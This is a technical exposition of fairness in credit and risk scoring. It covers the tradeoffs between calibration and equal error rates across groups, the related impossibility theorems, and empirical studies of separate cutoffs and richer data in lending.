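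A neutral signal gives a person in L a score of 0.3. When Darapaneni and colleagues lower L's cutoff to 0.3, the group's TPR rises to 73.4% and its FPR to 26.9%, which puts L at almost the same point on the curve as H at a cutoff of 0.5.

This score is not group-blind, because the calculation uses each group's base rate. If the lender left out the group label, it would judge people on the signal alone, which would remove the gap but leave the score uncalibrated within groups. The same pattern can arise in a group-blind score. In one scenario in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and the lender uses wealth as the score. In the wealthier group 88% would repay, compared with 12% in the poorer one. The two groups have the same ROC curve, but if the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, the TPR is 98% in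 the wealthier group and 50% in the poorer one.

Real scores can come close to this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* examines predictions of violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. The AUC was almost the same for both groups, at 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The nearly equal AUCs show that the score ranked people about equally well within each group, although the curves may still differ.

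### Strict and lenient cutoffs

Reich calls lending with a high cutoff a "cherry-picking market," because the lender accepts only the best prospects, and lending with a low cutoff a "lemon-dropping market," because the lender rejects only the worst. In Reich's examples, the gap is largest in cherry-picking markets, but whether that is true in general depends on how one measures the gap.

At a cutoff of 0.5, Darapaneni and colleagues report rates close to those from a signal that follows two bell curves 1.2 standard deviations apart, one for creditworthy people and one for future defaulters. Under that assumption, the rates at other cutoffs are as follows.

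| Cutoff | TPR in H | TPR in L | Gap in percentage points | TPR in H ÷ TPR in L | FNR in L ÷ FNR in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 73% | 18 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46% | 27 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 21% | 25 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 3% | 8 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

In percentage points, the gap is largest at middle cutoffs. It must shrink at both extremes, where the lender approves nearly all creditworthy applicants in both groups or hardly any. The ratio of the two groups' approval rates is largest at the strictest cutoff, where a creditworthy applicant in H is about four times as likely to get a loan as one in L. The ratio of their rejection rates is largest at the most lenient cutoff, where few creditworthy applicants are rejected, but those in L are more than five times as likely to be rejected as those in H.

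The two ratios move in these directions whenever the score is calibrated within groups and the ratio of H to L rises with the score. The ratio of TPRs is an average of *r* over approved people, so a stricter cutoff raises it by removing the lowest values. The ratio of false negative rates, H's divided by L's, is an average of *r* over rejected people, so a more lenient cutoff lowers it by removing the highest values, which increases L's relative disadvantage in rejections. Among the two hundred applicants, creditworthy people in H are 1.2 times as likely as those in L to be approved at a cutoff of 0.5 and 1.7 times as likely at 0.8. Creditworthy people in L are 3.6 times as likely as those in H to be rejected at 0.5 and 1.9 times as likely at 0.8.

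Whether a cutoff is strict depends on the applicants. In the simulation, a cutoff of 0.9 approves about 6% of H and 1% of L. In Reich and Vijaykumar's survey data, where about nine in ten people paid their bills, a similar cutoff approves roughly half of each group. It is a moderate cutoff for those applicants, and creditworthy people in H are only 1.16 times as likely to be approved as those in L. Requiring a 97% chance of repayment would be strict for the same applicants, and H's relative advantage would be larger if the ratio of H to L rises with the score.

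## How calibration limits equal error rates

When the groups' base rates differ, only a perfect score can be calibrated within each group and also have true and false positive rates that are equal across groups at every cutoff.

### Equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result, which concerns average scores. In their model, the lender knows certain inputs about each applicant and the share of people with those inputs who would repay. The group label adds nothing to the inputs, but this is no real restriction, because the label can be one of them. A scoring rule gives each combination of inputs a score, and it may divide people with identical inputs at random among several scores. They consider three requirements:

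- The score is calibrated within groups.
- Creditworthy people have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the positive class*).
- Future defaulters have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the negative class*).

A scoring rule can meet all three only if the inputs allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

To see why, let *y* be the average score of creditworthy people and *x* that of future defaulters, and suppose that both are the same in H and L. In a group with base rate *b*, the average score is *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*. Calibration makes this equal to *b*, so

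*b* = *x* + *b*(*y* − *x*).

Subtracting the equation for L from the one for H gives b_H − b_L = (b_H − b_L)(*y* − *x*). If the base rates differ, *y* − *x* must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every creditworthy person scores 1 and every future defaulter scores 0.

The subtraction still works if each group's average score misses its base rate by the same amount. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) use this to recover a result of Stewart and colleagues (2024), who replaced calibration with that weaker requirement. A score that overestimates both groups' base rates by the same amount therefore faces the same limit.

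Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three requirements even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Smola and Smola show that, for a calibrated score, the average distance between people's scores and their outcomes (1 for repayment, 0 for default) cannot exceed the larger of the two gaps in average scores divided by the difference in base rates. With base rates of 59% and 41%, keeping both gaps within one percentage point would require an average distance of at most 0.056, but in the example of two hundred applicants it is 0.37.

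### Equal predictive values

Chouldechova (2017) presented a related result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The paper studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups.

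Chouldechova proves that if two groups have different base rates and a decision has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both, the true and false positive rates cannot both be equal. In lending terms, the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It is also FPR × (1 − *b*) divided by TPR × *b*. Setting these equal gives

FPR / TPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

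With equal PPVs, the right-hand side is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so at least one of the two rates must differ. According to Smola and Smola, the only exceptions are decisions that approve no creditworthy applicants or no future defaulters.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its positive predictive values were about equal for the two groups at high-risk cutoffs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. Its false positive and false negative rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs.

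The theorem does not determine which rate will differ. If a lender had a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 50% in both groups, with the base rates from the example, its FPR would be 18% in H and 9% in L, but creditworthy people would be approved at the same rate in both groups. The theorem also requires equal PPVs, so it does not apply to the example at a cutoff of 0.5, where the PPVs are 69% and 62%.

### An accounting identity

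Elzayn and Goldin measure how far a score departs from calibration within groups and from equal average scores, and show how these departures are related. They assume only that the score is calibrated overall: among all applicants with a score of *s*, taken together, a share *s* would repay. The score may still be too high for one group and too low for the other. Their identity is

*C* + *B*₁ + *B*₀ = MSE × *D*.

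MSE is the mean squared error of the score, and *D* is H's share of creditworthy applicants minus its share of future defaulters. The three terms on the left are weighted gaps:

- *C* measures miscalibration. At each score, it takes the repayment rate in H minus the rate in L, and adds these differences up over all scores.
- *B*₁ is the average score of creditworthy people in H minus that of creditworthy people in L.
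- *B*₀ is the same difference among future defaulters.

The weight of each gap is *w* × *h*(1 − *h*), where *w* is the share of all applicants that the gap compares and *h* is the share of those applicants who belong to H. The weight is therefore largest when the gap compares many people and both groups are well represented among them.

The proof uses covariances. Let *Y* be 1 for people who would repay, *G* be 1 for members of H, and *Z* be the score. For a variable like *G* that is either 0 or 1, the difference between two group averages times *h*(1 − *h*) is a covariance with *G*. So *C* is the average covariance of *Y* and *G* among people with the same score, and *B*₁ + *B*₀ is the average covariance of *Z* and *G* among people with the same outcome. Splitting Cov(*Y*, *G*) by score, and then Cov(*Z*, *G*) by outcome, gives

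Cov(*Y*, *G*) = *C* + Cov(*Z*, *G*)

Cov(*Z*, *G*) = *B*₁ + *B*₀ + *D* × Var(*Z*).

The first line and the last term of the second both rely on overall calibration. Since Cov(*Y*, *G*) = *D* × Var(*Y*), the three weighted gaps add up to *D* × (Var(*Y*) − Var(*Z*)). For a calibrated score, Var(*Y*) − Var(*Z*) is the mean squared error.

The two hundred applicants provide a check. The score is calibrated within groups, so *C* is zero.

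| | Creditworthy | Future defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in H | 0.683 | 0.456 |
| Average score in L | 0.544 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Weight | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Gap × weight | 0.01683 | 0.01683 |

The left-hand side is 0.0337. On the right-hand side, the mean squared error is 0.187 and *D* is 0.18, because H has 59% of the creditworthy applicants and 41% of the future defaulters. Their product is also 0.0337. The two gaps are equal only because the groups in this example are mirror images of each other.

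Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". *D* is fixed for a given population, so the budget shrinks only if the score becomes more accurate. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can reduce one weighted gap only by increasing another.

However, the gaps can be positive or negative, so they can offset each other. Suppose again that the 30 people with a score of 0.5 who would repay are split unevenly between H and L.

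| Would repay, of the 30 in each group who score 0.5 | MSE × *D* | *C* | Gap in average score, among creditworthy people and among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in H, 15 in L | 0.034 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 18 in H, 12 in L | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.127 |
| 12 in H, 18 in L | 0.022 | −0.015 | 0.152 |

A small budget does not guarantee small gaps. In the last row, the base rates are closer together and the budget is smallest, but the gap in average scores is largest. The score underestimates people in L at 0.5, which makes *C* negative, and the other two terms must offset it.

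Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data with race as the group. They trained four kinds of model without race as an input, gave them more and more other inputs, and recalibrated each model overall. The estimated sum of the gaps stayed close to MSE × *D* and fell as the models became more accurate, although the share from each of the three terms changed. Since the identity is a theorem, the close match mainly shows that estimates made by sorting scores into 20 bins are accurate enough to use.

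In their second experiment, which is more informative about what happens in practice, they applied standard software for making models fairer and found that methods which reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another. Many also made the predictions less accurate, which enlarged the total. When they penalized a model for the gap in average scores, that gap shrank, but miscalibration grew. When they penalized only the gap in the positive class (for COMPAS, people who reoffend), the gap in the other class reversed direction.

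Developers can run into these limits without aiming for calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that, under reasonable conditions, ordinary training brings a score close to calibration within groups, and that the score violates equal error rates more strongly as it approaches the best possible predictor. This is compatible with the claim that accuracy shrinks the budget, because accuracy can improve in two ways. Better training on the same inputs can remove miscalibration that had been partly hiding the gap in error rates, whereas more informative inputs can make the best possible predictor itself more accurate.

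All these results concern outcomes with two values. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and equal average scores can sometimes coexist when a lender predicts what fraction of a debt each person will repay. In their example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half membership is unrelated to the outcome. People with the same score then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome always have the same score. The example depends on the groups differing only in how many members they have in each half, which is unlikely to be true of real borrowers.

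### From average scores to cutoffs

A person with a score of 0.7 would get a loan at every cutoff from 0 to 0.7 and at none above it, so they would be approved at 70% of all possible cutoffs. Averaging over the creditworthy members of a group shows that the group's average TPR, over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, equals the average score of its creditworthy members. In the example, the TPR in H is 100% for cutoffs up to 0.2, 93% from there to 0.5, 68% from there to 0.8, and zero above that. The average is

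0.2 × 100% + 0.3 × 93% + 0.3 × 68% + 0.2 × 0% = 68%,

which matches the average score of 0.683. The same argument applied to future defaulters shows that their average score equals the average FPR.

The identity implies that *B*₁ + *B*₀ must be positive if a score is calibrated within groups, prediction is imperfect and H has the higher base rate. Averaged over all cutoffs, H must therefore have a higher TPR, a higher FPR, or both.

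The average counts all cutoffs equally, including those that approve everyone or no one, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) instead average the size of the gap, ignoring its direction. They prove that the result is at least as large as the difference in average scores, and equal to it if the gap never changes direction, as in the example. They also propose giving more weight to cutoffs where many applicants' scores fall. Otherwise, a developer could shrink the average gap by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups fare alike, without changing anyone's rank.

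The gap need not disadvantage creditworthy people in L. In an earlier example, everyone in H had a score of 0.6, while half of L had 0.1 and half had 0.9. Creditworthy people have an average score of 0.60 in H and 0.82 in L, so their true positive rate, averaged over all cutoffs, is higher in L. The identity still holds because future defaulters average 0.60 in H and only 0.18 in L.

When must creditworthy people in L do worse on average? For a score that is calibrated within groups, the mean squared error in a group equals its base rate times the average amount by which its creditworthy members fall short of a score of 1:

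MSE = *b*(1 − *y*).

If the lender knew nothing about the individual members of H, it would give them all a score of b_H, and creditworthy people in H would fall short of a perfect score of 1 by 1 − b_H. Any useful information about them reduces this shortfall. Creditworthy people in L can therefore have as high an average score as those in H only if the mean squared error in L is at most b_L(1 − b_H).

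In the example of two hundred applicants, the mean squared error in L is 0.187, which is above the limit of 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.168, so the gap in average scores between creditworthy people in H and L would remain even if the lender discarded everything it knew about H. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a score calibrated within groups can equalize average scores among creditworthy people or among defaulters, but not both. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues call this unsatisfactory because it withholds information about people at random. The method would also fail in the example, because it could lower the average score of creditworthy people in H only from 0.68 to 0.59, which is still above the 0.54 in L.

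The same calculation applies to the survey experiment with more than 800 inputs, in which 93% of H and 89% of L paid their bills. The limit for L is 0.89 × 0.07, or about 0.062. In H, the mean squared error of a calibrated score cannot exceed 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065. If L were within its limit, the error for both groups together would be below 0.065, but Reich and Vijaykumar report 0.077. So if their score was calibrated within groups, L's error must have exceeded its limit, which means that creditworthy people in H had a higher average score than those in L, and therefore a higher average TPR.

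### Equal error rates at one chosen cutoff

A lender uses one cutoff at a time. Reich and Vijaykumar show that a score calibrated within groups can also produce equal true and false positive rates across groups at that cutoff. They do not require equal rates at other cutoffs, and they let the developer use the group label and assign scores partly at random.

A calibrated score can produce a set of decisions at a cutoff *c* only if the decisions meet two conditions in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) must be at least *c*, because it equals the average score of approved applicants, who all score at least *c*. Rejected applicants all score below *c*, so the share of them who would repay must also be below *c*, which means the negative predictive value (NPV) must exceed 1 − *c*. These conditions are also sufficient. If a set of decisions meets them, the developer can reproduce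 it with a calibrated score by giving all approved members of a group a score equal to the group's PPV and all rejected members a score of 1 − NPV.

Now suppose that both groups have a TPR of *t* and an FPR of *f*. The conditions become

*t* / *f* ≥ [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × [(1 − b_L) / b_L]

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *t*) > [(1 − *c*) / *c*] × [b_H / (1 − b_H)].

The first condition keeps L's approvals safe enough, and the second keeps H's rejections risky enough. The lender's data must also be informative enough to achieve these rates in both groups, which means the point (*f*, *t*) cannot lie above either group's ROC curve. More informative data raise the curves and make more combinations of *f* and *t* possible.

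In the example of two hundred applicants, the lender can equalize error rates at a cutoff of 0.5. It approves everyone with a score of 0.8 and rejects everyone with 0.2. Of the people with a score of 0.5, it approves a random 12.6% in H and 87.4% in L. On average, the TPR is then 71% and the FPR 29% in both groups.

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| New score of approved applicants (PPV) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
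| New score of rejected applicants (1 − NPV) | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The new scores are calibrated within groups, and a lender that approves everyone at or above 0.5 will make these decisions without looking at the group label. The groups now differ in their predictive values, as Chouldechova's theorem implies they must.

The gap also appears at other cutoffs. At 0.7, the new scores would give a loan to 71% of creditworthy people in H and none in L. At 0.3, they would give a loan to all creditworthy people in H and 71% of those in L. The new scores raise the mean squared error from 0.187 to 0.200 and the average gap between creditworthy people in H and L from 13.9 to 14.9 percentage points. Some loss of accuracy is typical. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that when one calibrated score is turned into another without adding information, the new scores are no more spread out than the old ones, so they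 cannot be more accurate. By the accounting identity, the weighted sum of the average gaps in TPR and FPR therefore cannot shrink.

At a cutoff of 0.8, the lender can give L and H the same TPR and FPR only by rejecting everyone, unless it gets better data. L's PPV would have to be at least 80%, so the lender could approve only the people in L with the top score, which would make L's TPR 5.8 times its FPR. H's TPR cannot exceed 2.8 times its FPR, even if the lender approves only people with the top score.

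Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS scores in Broward County with a cutoff of 0.54. The method removed the differences in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated for both groups. When they applied it to lending, they equalized only the true positive rate.

They also extend the method to cases where the lender's cutoff is known only to lie within some range, by assigning no scores in that range. The new scores, for example, work for any cutoff above 0.37 and up to 0.63. But the PPV must be at least as high as the top of the range, and the share of rejected applicants who would repay must be no higher than the bottom. As the range widens toward the full 0-to-1 scale, the decisions must approach perfect accuracy.

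### Equal rates at every cutoff

If two groups have equal true positive rates at every cutoff, their creditworthy members have the same average score. Equal false positive rates at every cutoff imply the same for their future defaulters. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, a score calibrated within each group can meet both of these conditions on average scores only if it predicts perfectly.

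Dropping calibration would make equal error rates possible at every cutoff, but the groups' overall approval rates would still differ. Smola and Smola prove that a score can equalize approval rates and both error rates at every cutoff only if it carries no information about who will repay.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the TPR. An imperfect score that is calibrated within groups can have equal TPRs at every cutoff, but only if L's extra defaulters all have a score of exactly 0. These defaulters are extra in proportion to creditworthy people, since L has 59 future defaulters for every 41 creditworthy people, while H has 41 for every 59.

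If TPRs are equal at every cutoff, creditworthy people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Calibration means that at each score *s* above zero, there are (1 − *s*)/*s* future defaulters for every creditworthy person. Both groups therefore have the same number of defaulters with scores above zero per creditworthy person, so any extra defaulters in L must have a score of 0.

For TPRs to be equal at every cutoff, L's 41 creditworthy people would need the same distribution of scores as H's 59 creditworthy people. Calibration would then require about 28.5 of L's future defaulters to have those same scores. The other 30.5 of L's 59 defaulters would need a score of 0, so the lender would have to identify more than half of L's future defaulters with certainty. Logistic regression never produces a probability of exactly 0, so when base rates differ, a calibrated logistic regression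 score must have unequal TPRs at one or more cutoffs.

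## What narrows the gap: separate cutoffs and better data

An imperfect score will rarely give two groups equal true positive rates at every cutoff, but a lender can narrow the gap at the cutoff it uses. Reich's theorem implies that closing the gap requires either approving more people from L than their share of creditworthy applicants or predicting L's repayment more accurately. Reich tried both approaches on the survey data.

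### Two remedies in the same survey

The baseline is a score built from assets, debt and income, with one cutoff for everybody. Under what Reich calls affirmative action, the lender keeps this score but gives L a lower cutoff to equalize the TPRs. Under affirmative information, the lender keeps a single cutoff but uses a better score for L. To simulate a lender with more facts about less-educated applicants, Reich trained a new model for L on a much larger set of survey answers, including food security, family structure and participation in social programs. People in H kept their three-input scores.

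In the 2021 version of the experiment, which predicts bill payment two years ahead, the extra answers reduced L's mean squared error only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092. If both scores were calibrated, the average score of creditworthy people in L rose from about 0.890 to 0.897. The average for creditworthy people in H must have been at least 0.93, the group's base rate, so a gap in true positive rates of about three percentage points or more remained on average over all cutoffs.

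The effect at a particular cutoff can be much larger. The three inputs reveal so little that most people in L probably had scores close to the group's base rate of 0.89. A lender with a cutoff of 0.91 would reject nearly all of them, and even modest new information could raise many of their scores above the cutoff.

Reich first lowered L's cutoff while leaving H's alone. The TPRs became about equal, but a smaller share of borrowers repaid. The added data also raised L's TPR at many cutoffs, though by less. However, a lender that has to accept riskier applicants from one group may become stricter with the other. Reich therefore let the lender choose its cutoffs again, to maximize

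profit = good loans − *k* × bad loans,

where *k* is the cost of a default relative to the profit on a good loan. For each value of *k*, Reich found the most profitable cutoffs in the data used to train the scores and calculated the TPRs among people held back from training.

Separate cutoffs equalized the TPRs by raising L's modestly and lowering H's. With the added data, H's TPR hardly changed, and L's rose above the level it reached with separate cutoffs, except at the lowest values of *k*. Separate cutoffs also made lending unprofitable at a lower relative cost of default. Once a default cost about 45 times the profit on a good loan, no pair of cutoffs with equal TPRs made money.

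The 2024 version also reports that separate cutoffs reduced profit at many values of *k* and tended to reduce the total number of good loans. The added data increased profit at every value of *k*, because the lender made more good loans and about the same number of bad ones as before. But Reich did not subtract the cost of collecting the data.

These results also need more caution than the 2021 ones, because the added answers may cover the same year as the bills. A household that missed the rent may have gone short of food in the same months, so the answers may partly record the hardship that the score is supposed to predict.

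### Why the rates meet in the middle

Suppose the scores are calibrated within groups and the lender must keep the TPRs equal. Let *t*_H and *t*_L be the two cutoffs, and let *N*_H and *N*_L be the numbers of creditworthy applicants. To raise both TPRs by one percentage point, the lender must approve another 1% of the creditworthy people in each group, and the best candidates are those just below the cutoffs. At a score of *t*, each creditworthy person comes with (1 − *t*)/*t* future defaulters, so approving them adds 1 − *k*(1 − *t*)/*t* to profit. At the most profitable pair of cutoffs, the gains and losses cancel:

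*N*_H × [1 − *k*(1 − *t*_H)/*t*_H] + *N*_L × [1 − *k*(1 − *t*_L)/*t*_L] = 0.

Each bracket is zero at the lender's ordinary cutoff, *k*/(*k* + 1). If L's cutoff is lower, L's bracket is negative, so H's bracket must be positive and H's cutoff must be above the ordinary one. With *k* = 10, the ordinary cutoff is 0.91. Given the survey's group sizes and base rates, a cutoff of 0.88 for L would require one of about 0.93 for H.

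H's cutoff rises because the lender loses very little by rejecting people just above it, since their loans roughly break even. A regulator that wanted to protect creditworthy people in H would have to hold H's cutoff fixed as well as require equal true positive rates.

### Extra data at strict and lenient cutoffs

Affirmative information works less well at lenient cutoffs because better data spread out L's scores. The wider spread moves some creditworthy people above a cutoff that is higher than most of L's scores, but it moves some below a cutoff that is lower than most of those scores.

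The two hundred imaginary applicants show both effects. Suppose new information divides the 30 people in L with a score of 0.5 into two sets of 15. In one set, 12 people would repay, so all 15 get a new score of 0.8. In the other, 3 would repay, so all 15 get a new score of 0.2. The last row of the table shows what happens if the lender learns the same amount about the 30 people in H with a score of 0.5.

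| | H, cutoff 0.8 | L, cutoff 0.8 | H, cutoff 0.5 | L, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 68% | 39% | 93% | 76% |
| New data on L only | 68% | 68% | 93% | 68% |
| New data on both groups | 88% | 68% | 88% | 68% |

At a cutoff of 0.8, new data on L alone close the gap. At 0.5, they widen it from 18 percentage points to 25, because three creditworthy people whom the lender used to approve now have a score of 0.2. If a default costs as much as a good loan earns, the lender's profit from L still rises from 12 units to 21, because it avoids 12 defaults and loses only three good loans. A lender with a lenient cutoff may therefore want data that make creditworthy people in L less likely to get a loan.

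In the example, the better data raise profit from L from 8 units to 14 for a lender with *k* = 2 and a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8. Since the data cover 30 people, the lender comes out ahead only if collecting them costs less per person than a fifth of the profit on a good loan. A cost that is small relative to the profit on a mortgage could be too high for a credit card.

### More data about everybody

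In their lending experiment, Reich and Vijaykumar tested what happens when the lender learns more about both groups. They compared the score built from more than 800 "non-sensitive" inputs with one built from the full survey, which has over 1,800 variables, including demographic ones. The lender again has *k* = 10 and a cutoff of about 0.9. Its loss is 1 for each creditworthy person it rejects and 10 for each future defaulter it approves, averaged over all applicants.

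| Score and rule | TPR in H | TPR in L | FPR in H | FPR in L | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited inputs, one cutoff | 60.3% | 51.8% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.591 |
| All inputs, one cutoff | 79.5% | 66.1% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 0.517 |
| All inputs, equal TPRs | 72.7% | 72.7% | 29.9% | 33.9% | 0.532 |

With all the inputs, creditworthy people in both groups were much more likely to get a loan. The TPR rose by 14 percentage points for L and 19 for H, so the gap grew from 8.5 to 13.4 points.

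A wider gap is consistent with the accounting identity, even though the mean squared error fell from 0.077 to 0.072, because the identity concerns a weighted sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, averaged over all cutoffs. If both scores were calibrated within groups, that sum must have shrunk by about 6%. At the lender's cutoff, the TPR gap grew, and the false positive rate went from slightly higher in L to higher in H. The gaps must therefore have narrowed at other cutoffs. The same thing happens among the imaginary applicants when the lender learns more about both groups. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 20 at a cutoff of 0.8, but grows from 18 to 20 at 0.5.

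The demographic inputs may also have contributed, if including education lowered the scores in L. The experiment added financial and demographic variables together, so it cannot separate their effects.

For the last row, Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the all-input scores so that a single cutoff would give both groups the same TPR. The resulting approvals have the same error rates as those from the best separate cutoffs. The TPR fell by 6.8 percentage points in H and rose by 6.6 in L. Because H has more creditworthy people, the total number of good loans fell, with about 35 fewer in H and 26 more in L for every 1,000 applicants.

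Both groups still did far better than with the limited inputs. L's TPR rose 21 points from the first row to the last, with 14 points coming from the richer data and seven from equalizing the rates.

The lender's profit per applicant, measured in units of the profit on a good loan, is the share of applicants who are creditworthy minus the loss. About 91% are creditworthy, so profit is roughly 0.32 with the limited inputs, 0.39 with all of them and 0.38 after equalizing. By these figures, equalizing costs about 4% of profit. It may cost more, because the error rates in the middle row, combined with the groups' sizes and base rates, imply a loss of about 0.50 rather than 0.517. The same calculation closely reproduces the other two losses. With a loss of 0.50, equalizing would cost about 8% of profit. Either way, a lender would earn more by using all the inputs and equalizing the rates than by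 using the limited inputs without equalizing.

### Separate cutoffs on actual credit records

Survey answers about household bills are a poor substitute for credit records. Meursault and colleagues used records from the Consumer Credit Panel, a random sample of 5% of Americans with a credit file. They took one in every hundred people from the panel, for the years 2000 to 2021, and compared those in low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighborhoods with everyone else. A neighborhood counts as LMI if its median income is below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it lies outside a metropolitan area.

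People counted as creditworthy if they did not fall 90 or more days behind on any account over a two-year period. The researchers left out anyone who was already that far behind. They chose about 100 of 457 possible inputs and fitted two models, a logistic regression and XGBoost. XGBoost is a machine-learning method that builds a series of decision trees, each meant to improve on the cases that the earlier ones predicted badly. They trained each model on two years of data and tested it on a later two-year period.

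In their main case, a default costs as much as four good loans earn. With the most profitable single cutoff for the XGBoost score, the TPR was 91% outside LMI neighborhoods and 85% inside them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a guide to this research, reports that LMI applicants had a lower TPR at any given cutoff. Real credit files therefore also show a gap at every cutoff, though between groups defined by neighborhood income instead of education.

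The false positive rates suggest that lower average repayment is not the only cause. At a given cutoff, future defaulters were somewhat more likely to be approved if they lived in an LMI neighborhood. The score therefore misclassified both creditworthy people and defaulters more often in LMI neighborhoods, so it was less informative about their residents.

Meursault and colleagues then lowered the LMI cutoff until the LMI TPR was also about 91%. They left the other cutoff unchanged so that no group's approvals would fall. When they applied cutoffs chosen this way to later data, equalizing the TPRs reduced the lender's simulated profit by about 0.6%.

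The cost is small partly because loans to the first applicants below a profitable cutoff nearly break even. Lowering the cutoff further brings in riskier applicants, so closing half of the gap should cost less than half as much as closing all of it. The survey lender faced a larger cost partly because its gap was twice as wide and each default cost it the profit from ten good loans instead of four.

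The lower cutoff also harms some borrowers. The share of all LMI residents who would get a loan and then default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Default can bring aggressive debt collection and court action, and it makes later borrowing harder. With the same change in cutoff, the share who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, according to the working paper. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported cost. There would be more than five extra good loans for each extra default. If a default costs the lender only as much as four good loans earn, its profit should have increased.

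The XGBoost model earned about 1% more than the logistic regression when each had a single cutoff. A lender that switched to XGBoost and equalized the TPRs would therefore close a gap of seven percentage points and still earn slightly more than before. In the version of the study published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2025, Meursault and colleagues likewise conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cutoffs. But the lender would earn even more by using XGBoost with a single cutoff, so switching models gives it no financial reason to equalize the rates.

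### When credit files contain less information

A lower repayment rate and less informative credit files can each lower a group's TPR on their own. Among the two hundred applicants, the whole gap comes from L's lower repayment rate. But two groups with the same repayment rate can still have different TPRs if one group's credit files contain less information.

Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) measured this difference in information for US mortgage applicants. They combined the credit records of 50 million people with property records, data on lenders and a marketing database that included socioeconomic characteristics. They looked at whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, these defaults were highly correlated with mortgage defaults.

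They examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. Such a difference could arise because the model fits some groups badly, their files contain too little information, or their defaults are harder to predict from any past data.

A badly fitting model does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and also gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither narrowed the gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of it. These include how many loans a file covers and for how long, whether it shows past defaults, and how varied the accounts are. The rest of the gap was concentrated among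 people with no record of default. Adding data on payday loans did not explain it, but some groups' defaults did appear harder to predict.

These findings are less encouraging than those of Albanesi and Vamossy, whose machine-learning model improved predictions for low-income and minority borrowers. Both can be true, because a new model may improve predictions for a group and still be less accurate for that group than for everyone else. In the neighborhood study, both models were less accurate for LMI residents.

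Blattner and Nelson also estimated how approvals would change if credit scores were equally precise for every group. Their model of a mortgage lender assumes that default risk and score errors are normally distributed. To study borderline applicants, they used the fact that banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve their communities. Comparing these extra borrowers with the average borrower shows how much the lender can tell about applicants. The standard deviation of score errors was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

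Blattner and Nelson estimate that equal precision would reduce the differences in approval rates by up to half. Almost half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to reject. They held each group's actual default risk fixed, so the remaining differences have other causes, including differences in default risk. These estimates are for approval rates, and the TPR gap might shrink by more or less. In Reich's normal model, equal precision still leaves a gap when the groups' averages differ.

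Thin files can also persist because people without access to credit build up little credit history, which leaves the next lender with little information. Lowering the cutoff could give more people a record of repayment, although it would also leave more with a record of default.

A more recent study by Cecilia Ying and Haokun Du, described in *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026), used 1.53 million loan applications with 465 items of information each. All four machine-learning methods they tried were less accurate for applicants with sparse financial histories, such as students and recent immigrants, by up to 20% depending on the measure. Ying and Du then gave applicants different cutoffs according to how complete their histories were. *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (Ying and Thomas, 2024) used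 an earlier version of this method to address differences by gender. A practical advantage of basing cutoffs on completeness is that the lender does not need to know an applicant's education, race or sex.

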